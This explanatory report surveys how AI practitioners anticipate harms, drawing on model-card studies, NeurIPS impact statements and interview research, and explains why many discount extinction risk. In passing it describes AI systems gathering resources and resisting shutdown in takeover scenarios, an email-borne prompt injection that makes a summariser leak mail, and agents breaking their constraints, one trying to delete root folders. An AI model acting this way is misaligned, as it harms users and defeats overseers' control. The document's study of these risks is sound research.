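# How AI practitioners anticipate harms from their own projects, and why many discount predictions of catastrophe

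## Who are AI practitioners, and what separates a project harm from a doom narrative?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to imagine, before or during development, how those systems could cause harm. This is called *anticipation*. When asked what they expect, most practitioners describe errors, unfair decisions or misuse. A few describe AI wiping out humanity or permanently taking control from it. Researchers have counted both kinds of answer for several years, and their results look contradictory. In one large survey, extinction hardly comes up, while in another, a sizeable minority of the same profession puts the chance of catastrophe above one in ten. This is partly because different people answered different questions.

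### Who counts as a practitioner

An AI practitioner is anyone whose job is to research, build, test or deploy AI systems, whether in a university, a company or government. The term covers many different jobs. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with 44 people found through LinkedIn events on AI. About two thirds were managers, data scientists, researchers and software engineers, and the rest included a lawyer, a diplomat and a salesman of customer-service bots. The 16 interviewees in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) came mostly from the car industry and included deep-learning engineers, a product owner and a quality lead. No register of the profession exists. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a study of commercial AI teams, researchers could not filter for AI practitioners directly,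 so they searched for related skills such as coding and used screening questions to exclude people without AI experience.

Where people work probably affects what they worry about. A university researcher publishes methods that others may use for anything, and may never meet a user. A product engineer typically builds an application around a model that another company trained, and hears when the application breaks. An employee of a frontier company, one of the few that train the most capable models, works on a general-purpose system and may see it months before the public does.

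In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards calling catastrophic risks overstated, while AI safety researchers firmly disagreed. However, only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 people, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations, so it is a better guide to the views of academics than to those of engineers at frontier companies.

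### One office product, two stories

Suppose a team is adding a feature to an office email program that summarises long threads in three lines. In one thread, a client moves a deadline from Friday to Wednesday. The summary leaves this out, and an employee who read only the summary misses the deadline. This is a *project-specific harm*, meaning a harm that one can trace to a particular system, a particular use and the people it hurt.

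Someone on the same team may also have read that a future AI system will seize control of the world. Such predictions usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or something more capable. A *doom narrative* is an account that ends in human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The label doesn't imply that the account is false. Academics call the danger itself *existential risk*, which Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defines as the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

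| | The dropped deadline | The takeover |
|---|---|---|
| System involved | The summariser, in the version the team is about to ship | A system that nobody has built yet |
| Chain of causes | Short: the model omits a line, the reader trusts the summary, the client gets nothing on Wednesday | Long: developers fail at *alignment* (making a system pursue what they intend), the system gathers resources and resists shutdown because both help with almost any goal, and people cannot stop it |
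| People harmed | The employee and the client | Everyone |
| Time scale | Days after release | Years or decades, with wide disagreement about how many |
| Test before release | The team can run old threads with known deadlines through the summariser and count the omissions | Nobody can rehearse the whole chain, though researchers can test single links, such as whether a current model tries to avoid shutdown |

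The last row probably matters most in day-to-day work. A team can count the summariser's omissions and try to reduce them, but it has no similar measure for the takeover story. This difference in testability has no bearing on how likely a takeover is. Many project-specific harms also escape testing. For example, no trial run would reveal that, after a year with the summariser, half the office has stopped reading its own mail.

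Kasirzadeh notes that researchers more often draw the line by scope and severity, meaning how far the harm spreads and whether society can recover from it. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who left Google to speak openly about the dangers, drew it this way in 2023. He distinguished his own worries from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, saying he did not think her concerns were "existentially serious".

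Some harms, such as those from cyberattacks, fit neither column. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email that makes the summariser leak part of the mailbox. This is still a project-specific harm, and the team can test for it. But the general-purpose model underneath the summariser may also be able to find flaws in other people's software and write code to exploit them. That model exists today, and its developer can test for this ability before release, just as the team can test for dropped deadlines. However, the victims may never have heard of the product (patients of a hospital whose network goes down, for example), the harm depends on a criminal's decisions, and it is hard to set an upper limit on the damage.

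It is also unclear who should worry about this. The summariser team did not train the model, and the company that trained it cannot know everyone who will use it. The bot salesman whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody accountable for the whole.

Kasirzadeh blurs the line between project harms and doom narratives by distinguishing two ways existential catastrophe could happen. In the familiar *decisive* picture, it is one abrupt event. In the *accumulative* picture, smaller AI-driven disruptions interact and gradually weaken markets, institutions and public trust, until a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also treats existential risk as something that incremental AI development could produce. One deadline missing from a summary doesn't threaten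 civilisation, but a country whose courts and ministries act on summaries that nobody checks might be more vulnerable to such a shock.

Not everyone would call this an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the term for a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events that is bad in sum. The dispute is partly about words, but the substantive disagreement is over whether small failures compound or institutions mostly repair themselves. Someone who expects small failures to compound has less reason to separate the two columns of the table.

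### Three ways to discount a catastrophe

People use the word "discounting" for three quite different beliefs. An engineer on the summariser team who dismisses the takeover story may think a takeover is *impossible*, because software has no goals of its own and people can always switch it off. She may think it possible but *improbable*, with a chance of one in a thousand. Or she may put the chance at one in ten and still think it is *not a priority*, because face-recognition systems are causing wrongful arrests now.

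Field used a related division from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which separates technical objections that the danger isn't real ("we can always just turn off our AIs") from priority objections that it doesn't deserve attention yet (AGI is too far away). People combine these positions in different ways. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

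Surveys differ in which of these beliefs they measure. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with 2,778 respondents, included a question about the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which measures how likely people think the outcome is. O'Donovan and colleagues instead used an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3% of respondents named existential risk. This is closer to a measure of *salience*, meaning how readily a worry comes to mind without prompting. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the 3% as those who "prioritise" existential risks, which is fair, but the other 97% don't necessarily think extinction is impossible. An engineer who puts the chance at one in ten could still answer "misinformation".

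In the same survey, answers depended heavily on whether respondents were given a list of harms. When they could tick as many listed harms as they liked, the use of people's data without consent was among the top three. Only 4% raised privacy when answering in their own words.

Researchers also shape the answers by limiting what people can talk about. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) studied engineers who build products on existing AI models. Its interviewers steered participants back to practical failures whenever they brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence replacing humans. This suited the study's purpose, but it means the results can't show that such engineers don't think about superintelligence. A focus on catastrophe can also put off potential respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich,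 a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers because many of its questions came from what he called an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, and Dietterich pointed out that not every AI researcher takes this as given.

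Some people never make an estimate at all. One practitioner whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed said of hearing "catastrophic" and other big-sounding words, "I switch off completely". This reaction doesn't fit any of the three senses very well.

People also define the key terms differently. Field defined AGI for respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Kasirzadeh uses the term for capabilities comparable to human intelligence and calls anything beyond that "superintelligence". A person could reasonably think AGI is close under one definition and distant under the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some experts use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean permanent disempowerment, and that many give a probability without a timeframe.

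For the companies that pursue it, AGI is also the centre of a *sociotechnical imaginary*, a term Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced for a shared picture of the future that a technology will or should bring. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the frontier companies, describe their mission as building AGI for humanity's benefit. The summariser team may picture a more modest future, in which office workers are free from their inboxes, and a takeover has no obvious place in that future.

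### How extinction became a public topic

Warnings about machines taking over are older than electronic computers. Kasirzadeh traces them from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who began treating the subject systematically in 2002. In 2023, new people became willing to make such warnings in public.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a 22-word statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble more than twice as long explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. Nobody from Meta's leadership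 signed, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The sentence gives no probability or date for extinction and doesn't explain how it would happen. Signers agreed to little more than treating the risk as a priority, so a person who put the chance at 1% could sign next to one who put it at 90%. Critics also mostly disputed the priority. A commentary in Scientific American argued that the real threat from AI is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and dismissed AI's power to wipe out humanity as imagined. The argument has continued, and in July 2026 employees of frontier companies issued their own public statement.

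Over the same period "doomer" became the standard insult for people who warn that AI could cause extinction. By 2008 the word was circulating on internet forums about peak oil, whose members expected society to collapse once oil production began to fall, and some of them were happy to call themselves doomers. A cartoon of a despairing young man spread the word further in 2018, and climate pessimists took it up after that. People who warn of extinction from AI are mostly unwilling to use it of themselves. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studied the AI safety scene around San Francisco, said in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he had never heard anyone in it call themselves a doomer. Some people in those circles do use the word for others as a neutral shorthand. The ethicist Brian Green told TechTarget that it works as "a group signifier" for effective accelerationists, who want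 AI to advance as fast as possible. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, notes that many of the people given the label would be more likely to call themselves advocates for AI safety. It also quotes David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

The label "doomer" is a poor guide to what anyone believes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the 2023 statement, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate of the chance of doom as 10 to 25%. He also told an interviewer that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the severe risks he expects from AI, he asks readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means treating doom as inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a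 quasi-religious way. By August, according to Fortune (2026), he was defending himself against the charge that he had been too negative about AI and blaming social media clips for making him sound gloomier than his essays.

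## What harms do practitioners name when they document their own systems?

Surveys cover practitioners' views on AI in general, but the largest written record of the harms they expect from their own work is in model cards and broader impact statements. A *model card* is a short document that developers publish with an AI model to describe its uses, limits and risks. A *broader impact statement* is a passage in a research paper on how the work might affect society. In both, practitioners mostly write about errors, bias and privacy, and hardly ever about extinction or loss of control. However, many practitioners copied the text, left it blank or wrote it in a hurry, so these documents are only weak evidence of what they believe.

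### Half a million model cards

Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, later adopted them and offers a template with a section for bias, risks and limitations. Developers don't have to fill it in.

Most practitioners name no harms when they document their models. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, downloaded all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. They found such a section on 64,116 cards (14%), but about 85% of these had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template's request for information unchanged. Only 9,668 cards (2% of the total) named a risk, and removing duplicates left 2,672 different texts. Rao and colleagues suspect that people who adapt an existing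 model often reuse its risk section.

The cards would have taken too long to read by hand, so the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out each risk and rewrite it as a short phrase beginning with a verb, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". On a sample of 50 cards, its output agreed with human readers 90% of the time. The researchers then used GPT-4o to sort each risk into one of seven categories. Because its answers varied, they ran the sorting three times and kept a category only if it came up at least twice. These categories matched human judgement for 84% of a sample of 50 risks.

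Two of the researchers then merged near-identical entries by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks. When they checked the categories across the whole catalogue, they disagreed with fewer than 1%. Agreement was probably much higher than the earlier 84% because some risks fit two categories, and someone checking a label will often accept either.

The entries vary widely in precision. One developer reported trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), and another reported "biases toward anime female characters". Others wrote only that a model "makes mistakes". Many also warned against certain uses, for example by saying that a model can't replace professional legal advice.

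Developers have become less forthcoming as the site has grown. Counts from Rao and colleagues imply that the share of cards on which a developer named at least one risk fell from at least 13% in an October 2022 snapshot of 32,111 cards to about 2% in 2024. The share with a risk section fell only from 17% to 14%, but that includes blank sections, and the newer cards include tens of thousands of untouched templates.

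People who publish popular models write more about risks and limitations. According to *RiskRAG* (2025), 39% of the 100 most downloaded models in the 2022 data had a section on them, compared with 17% overall. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found safety-related fields for 75% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers a much broader set of about 98,000 models and reports a safety risk assessment for only 10% and technical limitations for 17%. Its automated tool probably missed a lot, since it found no statement of intended use on any card. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse on 12 of 18 popular cards.

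In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), about 65 of 100 Hugging Face model cards covered safety evaluation, but rarely in depth. Chae and colleagues criticize disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" that don't indicate what the developers tested. They also found that, within the top 500 models, download counts were barely related to how thoroughly developers had documented their models. Documentation depended more on the company. Meta and Google, for example, used more safety-related terms than Alibaba's Qwen team.

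### Developers, researchers and the news

Rao and colleagues compared the developers' risks with two other collections. They used the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, to represent researchers' concerns. The AI Incident Database uses media reports to collect cases in which AI caused harm or failed in practice, and it held 869 cases in January 2025. GPT-4o sorted these incidents into the same seven categories. The developers' figures count all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies. The 40% in the researchers' column is the remainder after subtracting the shares of the other five categories from 100%.

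| Type of harm | Developers (model cards) | Researchers (MIT Risk Repository) | Recorded harms (AI Incident Database) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | about 40% with the next row | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | about 40% with the row above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
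| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Bias and system failures make up 81% of what developers mention and 51% of recorded harms, so developers are worrying about things that do happen. In one incident, Google's image search showed 11 rows of male chief executives before the first woman, a Barbie doll. In another, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

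The widest gap is in malicious use, which makes up 4% of the harms developers name but 22% of recorded incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of all recorded incidents, including the use of deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. Their data support this best for developers and malicious use, because the researchers' share for malicious use is 17%, not far below the 22% among incidents, and the developers' share for misinformation is 10%, close to the 13% among incidents.

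GPT-4o's mistakes could explain some of the gap. The researchers tested it on the MIT Risk Repository, which people had already sorted by hand. Its labels matched theirs 83% of the time, and its most common error was labeling a risk as malicious use when they had put it in another category. If it made the same error with incidents, the 22% figure for malicious use is too high. But about four in five of the incidents it labeled malicious use would have to be mislabeled for the true figure to match the developers' 4%.

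Copying may be a bigger problem. Developers mention each distinct risk about 13 times on average, so a single widely copied card could shift the developers' percentages considerably. Oddly, Rao and colleagues report the same two leading shares, 44% and 37%, for their catalogue of distinct risks, which excludes copies. If both sets of figures are right, copying made little difference to the overall mix.

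### Why misuse rarely gets onto a card

The email summariser's team can count the deadlines its summaries leave out, check whether the summaries get worse when the emails are in Spanish, and report both results on a model card. But no test would measure how many fraudsters will use the tool to search stolen mailboxes for invoices worth forging. Rao and colleagues' explanation for the gap is roughly that misuse depends on unpredictable human behaviour, which is hard for researchers to anticipate and even harder for developers.

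Model developers are also several steps away from the victims. One entry in the catalogue, for a text-to-video model, is "outputs realistic faces". The developer can see this by looking at the output. It could lead to fake dating profiles, forged political speeches or just cheap advertisements, and the developer has little say in which. (How teams get from a property like this to a list of harms is a subject of its own.)

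The intended reader may also affect which harms developers name. Developers write model cards for people who are about to use the model, and a warning that it fails on long texts helps those people more than an instruction not to commit fraud. Some developers put such prohibitions in a separate acceptable use policy, and Chae and colleagues found that 21% of the top 500 models had one. Developers may therefore think about misuse more than their risk sections suggest. They also have an interest in presenting their models favourably, which Chae and colleagues acknowledge as a general weakness of model cards.

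The incident database almost certainly doesn't show the true mix of harms, so it is a weak basis for saying that developers "over-report" bias and "under-report" fraud. Journalists report deepfake scams, but few would write about a classifier that mislabels long texts. Routine failures may therefore be more common than the database suggests, which would make the developers' emphasis more reasonable. The database can also miss slow harms entirely. If office workers gradually lose the habit of reading their own mail, there is no single event for a reporter to cover. Its 4% figure for social, economic and environmental harm is therefore a poor guide to how much of that harm AI causes.

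The researchers' column counts how often risks appear in published frameworks, which differs from how seriously researchers take them. Many developers are also researchers, so the two groups overlap. The developers' column leaves out internal company records, which may contain far more than teams published. The comparison also mixes different kinds of system, since 62% of the models in the catalogue are language models, while the incidents involve systems ranging from search engines to robots.

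### The year everyone had to answer

Conference papers provide a more complete record, because for one year NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a broader impact statement. It adopted the idea in 2020 from a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht, who had proposed in 2018 that peer review should consider the harmful consequences of research as well as the good ones. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the organisers wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure".

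The consequences for authors were mild. Those who did theoretical work could write that the requirement didn't apply to them, and the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. Reviewers could separately flag ethical problems. Of more than 9,000 submissions, 13 went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors revise the statement or remove problematic data.

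In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, with rates of 25% in theory and 2% in applications. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words related to "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure.

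For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos closely read a random sample of 300 statements. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and employment and the media (chiefly fake news and deepfakes) in about 6% each. These figures overstate how often authors predicted harm, because they include benefits. The 19% for privacy, for example, includes authors who wrote that a method would protect privacy as well as those who feared more surveillance. Some authors also used "bias" in a purely statistical sense, and their meaning wasn't always clear.

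Only 10% of authors mentioned when the effects might occur, and they usually only distinguished immediate effects from long-term ones. Many authors placed a brief warning at the end of an otherwise positive paragraph. One team, for example, described the benefits of its work and then added that any reinforcement learning method (one that trains a system by trial and error) "runs the risk of being applied to military activities".

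Haste probably explains some of this. In a survey of 50 researchers that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half less than one. The organisers gave little guidance and did not reward good statements. Ashurst and colleagues also suspect that some authors confused the exercise with grant applications, where "broader impacts" usually means benefits. The exercise also came too late to change what most authors built. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most wrote their statement near the end of the project, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the research was already well advanced.

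### From statement to checklist

After a year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a required checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and possible negative effects on society. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. Authors could now answer "no" to the question about negative impacts without being rejected for it, and any discussion of those impacts counted towards the page limit, though the organisers allowed one extra page.

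Many authors stopped discussing societal impact in 2021. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found such a discussion in 33% of that year's papers, whereas about 90% of authors had attempted one in 2020. The two figures come from studies that used different methods, but that is very unlikely to explain so large a drop. The drop suggests that many authors wrote statements in 2020 only because NeurIPS required them.

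Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the 2021 discussions and found that authors mostly attributed harm to things outside their own work. In 14% of the discussions, authors wrote about malicious users, and in 18% about people applying the method to the wrong task or in the wrong setting. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in only 11%, and had put one into practice in 2%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as authors denying agency or responsibility, which seems a little harsh on someone who invents a better way to remove noise from photographs and can't control who uses it. But the discussions do show that authors can recognise misuse without treating it as something for them to prevent.

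Similar requirements have spread to other conferences, and *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) lists leading ones on machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, now publishes authors' completed checklists alongside their papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can now see the answers, which can still be short. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which evaluates prediction methods, answers the societal impact question in two sentences. The second says the work has "no obvious or inherent / direct links to potential harms", which may well be true for a study of that kind.

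### Extreme risks outside the frontier companies

Extreme risks almost never appear on ordinary model cards. In Rao and colleagues' catalogue, the category closest to an AI takeover is "AI pursuing its own goals", which contains fewer than 1% of the risks developers list and fewer than 1% of recorded harms. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) summarises a separate analysis of ethical content in 256 cards, in which the most common themes were risky model behaviour, intended uses and ways to reduce risk.

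Chae and colleagues report that 256 of the 500 most downloaded models had documentation with at least one keyword for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but this is not evidence that half of these developers discuss weapons of mass destruction. The keyword list includes any word beginning with "capabilit" or "danger", so documentation that mentions a model's multilingual capabilities would count.

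For most models, it is sensible to leave extreme risks out of the documentation. A small program that sorts product reviews, for example, could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. The omission matters more for large open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts their capabilities 6 to 12 months behind those of the best proprietary models, and suggests that their developers currently have little incentive to disclose how they manage risk.

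The law also requires little of these developers. As Chae and colleagues explain, California requires companies to publish how they assess catastrophic risks only if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most open-weight models fall below that threshold. Frontier companies publish separate, much longer risk reports that do cover catastrophic risks.

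Extreme risks are just as rare in the impact statements. Extinction and loss of control are absent from the themes that Nanayakkara and colleagues identified and from the 30 most common society-related words that Ashurst and colleagues counted, though both studies could have missed a few isolated mentions. Liu and colleagues did find authors who warned that their work could help someone develop biochemical weapons. All the papers examined in these studies date from 2020 and 2021, before extinction became a public topic, so they can't show whether authors have since become more willing to mention it.

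The forms also give authors little reason to mention catastrophe. The current NeurIPS handbook (2026) lists eight areas of concern: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias and fairness. An author could discuss extinction under "safety", which covers technology that might "harm, injure or kill people", but the list doesn't prompt it. The more demanding "safety card" that Chae and colleagues propose for open-weight models has boxes for medical advice, self-harm, child safety and attempts to bypass safeguards, but none for weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey showed how much a list of harms can change people's answers. A practitioner who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten could honestly fill in all these forms without mentioning it.

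Authors can also leave risks they know about out of a paper. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that do machine-learning engineering on their own, which is closer to the usual takeover stories than the work in most conference papers. The NeurIPS checklist asks whether a paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. Its authors answered "No" and explained that the paper covered the benefits but had no equally concrete discussion of risks such as unsafe model changes and reward misspecification, which means giving an agent a goal that differs from what its designers want.

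## How do practitioners work out what could go wrong with a project?

Model cards and impact statements show only the result of whatever thinking a team did beforehand, so researchers have mostly studied that thinking by interviewing practitioners. Nearly all interviewees agree that foreseeing harm is important, but very few do it in an organised way. Practitioners are good at spotting harms that would also damage the product. They miss many others, or notice them and leave them to somebody else.

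Most of the evidence is practitioners' own accounts of their work, which is a weakness because people describe what they remember doing or wish they had done. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners in companies, and interviews were the main method in 106 of them. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them as they go.

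### Usually an afterthought

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly on AI. The team chose people whose research could lead to systems the public uses. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. The interviewees wrote about consequences when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it. Otherwise the subject came up by chance, in a lab meeting or a chat with a colleague.

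Inexperience doesn't explain this, since 18 of the 20 had already worked on something that had unintended consequences. One researcher had put a prototype online expecting hardly anyone to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights debugging it and answering critics on Twitter.

One of the rare studies to include workplace observation found much the same in industry. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation. The organisation already had a governance team, templates and step-by-step instructions for assessing harm. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings to which teams had invited the governance staff. A data scientist filling in a design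 template completed only the section on data sources, which she needed for her immediate task, and skipped those on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

The invited governance staff and the outside observers should, if anything, have encouraged people to raise the subject. But the researchers observed only one organisation and little of its informal conversation, where Do and colleagues' interviewees said such things usually came up.

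Suppose the email summariser's team does set aside an afternoon to work out what could go wrong. A thorough team would list the product's uses and the people it affects, imagine failures and misuse, judge how bad each would be, and decide who should act. None of these studies describes a team doing all of this in order, but they show where people tend to stop.

### Listing the uses

Everyone on the team expects people to use the summariser to catch up on long email threads. But a manager could run it over the whole department's mail to see who has been slow to reply, and a lawyer could use it to decide which of 40,000 emails to read before a trial.

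Many practitioners consider only a project's intended use. Several interviewees in Do and colleagues' study assumed that a project with a good purpose would do little harm. "Researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful", one said. Another, whose work was meant to reduce an existing problem, thought ethical concerns didn't really apply to that work.

People who build general tools struggle to predict harms for nearly the opposite reason. Their tools have too many possible uses to list. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. One, an academic who had found a way to make machine-learning models more accurate, described its applications as "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked whether any use would concern him, he could think only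 of the general ways people can abuse any machine learning.

A client's description of a project sometimes hides its intended use. One engineer's team was working for a client that had asked for "object tracking". She looked through the videos the client had supplied to train the system and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. The system would have tracked their movements and reported anyone taking a break as doing nothing. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the team who inspected the footage.

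### Listing the people affected

The garment workers would have been neither users nor customers of the software, and lists of affected people often leave out such bystanders. The summariser's obvious user is the employee who reads the summaries, but it also affects people who never agreed to its use. One is the client whose message about a new deadline gets shortened. Another is the colleague whose illness someone mentions in a thread, and who then finds it in a summary sent to the whole department.

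Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read the impact statements in early versions of 35 papers from the 2020 NeurIPS conference. Some authors counted benefits to companies or governments as benefits in general, and took "harm" to mean anything that might delay the technology's adoption. Boyarskaya and colleagues also mention people who are easily forgotten, such as academics whom students rate on a website, or musicians whose income depends on a recommendation system. Their short workshop paper gives no counts, so it shows that authors make these mistakes but not how often.

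Who takes part in the exercise affects which harms it uncovers. One of Do and colleagues' interviewees blamed a lack of diversity in the research team for a system that users found "deeply offensive", and brought in a wider range of people afterwards. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws), notes that people's own experiences often reveal harms that others would overlook. Participants' jobs matter too. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Corbett and colleagues held focus groups with 30 people in six kinds of job, from engineering to communications. The participants' differing views brought out risks to individuals, professions and society.

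Companies don't always use the knowledge they have. Widder and Nafus interviewed a user-experience researcher who spoke to customers regularly, but software engineers usually filled in the ethics assessment, and he had understood that doing so "was not my role". According to Deng and colleagues, teams have consulted users more often since 2023, though usually after settling the main features. At that stage, users can still get the summariser's team to add a warning, but are unlikely to change whose mail the tool can read.

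### Imagining failures and misuse

Boyarskaya and colleagues borrow the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke used it for forecasts that picture the future in too little detail, and distinguished it from a "failure of nerve", which stops people from imagining entirely new possibilities. Boyarskaya and colleagues consider failures of nerve less of a problem in AI, because people have seen the field succeed and now expect an AI solution to almost anything. Someone who fears extinction might reply that many AI researchers still have failures of nerve. Someone who accepts that the summariser will work but pictures only people who use it sensibly would be showing a failure of imagination.

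Practitioners are quite good at imagining failures that would spoil the product. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents, meaning systems that choose and carry out actions with little supervision. Nineteen talked about inaccurate results, 16 about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 about leaks of confidential or personal information. Seven worried about errors that build up from one step to the next. The summariser's team would face the same problem if it let the product answer emails and move meetings, because a misread date would then spread to other people's calendars.

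Some of the failures developers described resemble a small part of an AI takeover story. Eight developers worried that an agent would break the rules they had given it, and one of them said that the constraints "are not really constraints". A security team had flagged another developer's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", which would delete the files a computer needs to run. These developers treated rule-breaking by agents as an engineering problem, which they could work on without having a view on extinction.

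Lee and colleagues found much less concern about effects beyond the product, such as job losses. They also list privacy among the neglected subjects, even though 14 developers had brought up leaks. Perhaps developers worry more about an agent leaking data than about whether it should have the data.

Misuse is easier to dismiss. One language researcher told Do and colleagues that anyone who wanted to produce fake news on a large scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model". This may well be true of one modest research model. But the people who do produce fake news must be using something, and almost any developer could say the same by pointing to a better model.

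Others trusted their university's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects, to catch problems. One thought the board "eliminates most of the foreseeable negative effects". These boards protect a study's participants, and US rules forbid them to consider a project's wider effects on society. Industry developers may not have even this kind of review. Nine developers at IBM said that agents were too new for established guidance or expertise to exist, so they relied on their own judgement.

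### Judging how bad it would be

Lee and colleagues randomly picked five of the risks each developer considered relevant, then asked the developer to rank them and explain the order. Fourteen developers considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, and 13 considered whether it would put users off. Twelve thought about how severe failures would be after release, 11 about breaking regulations, and nine about what clients or the business wanted.

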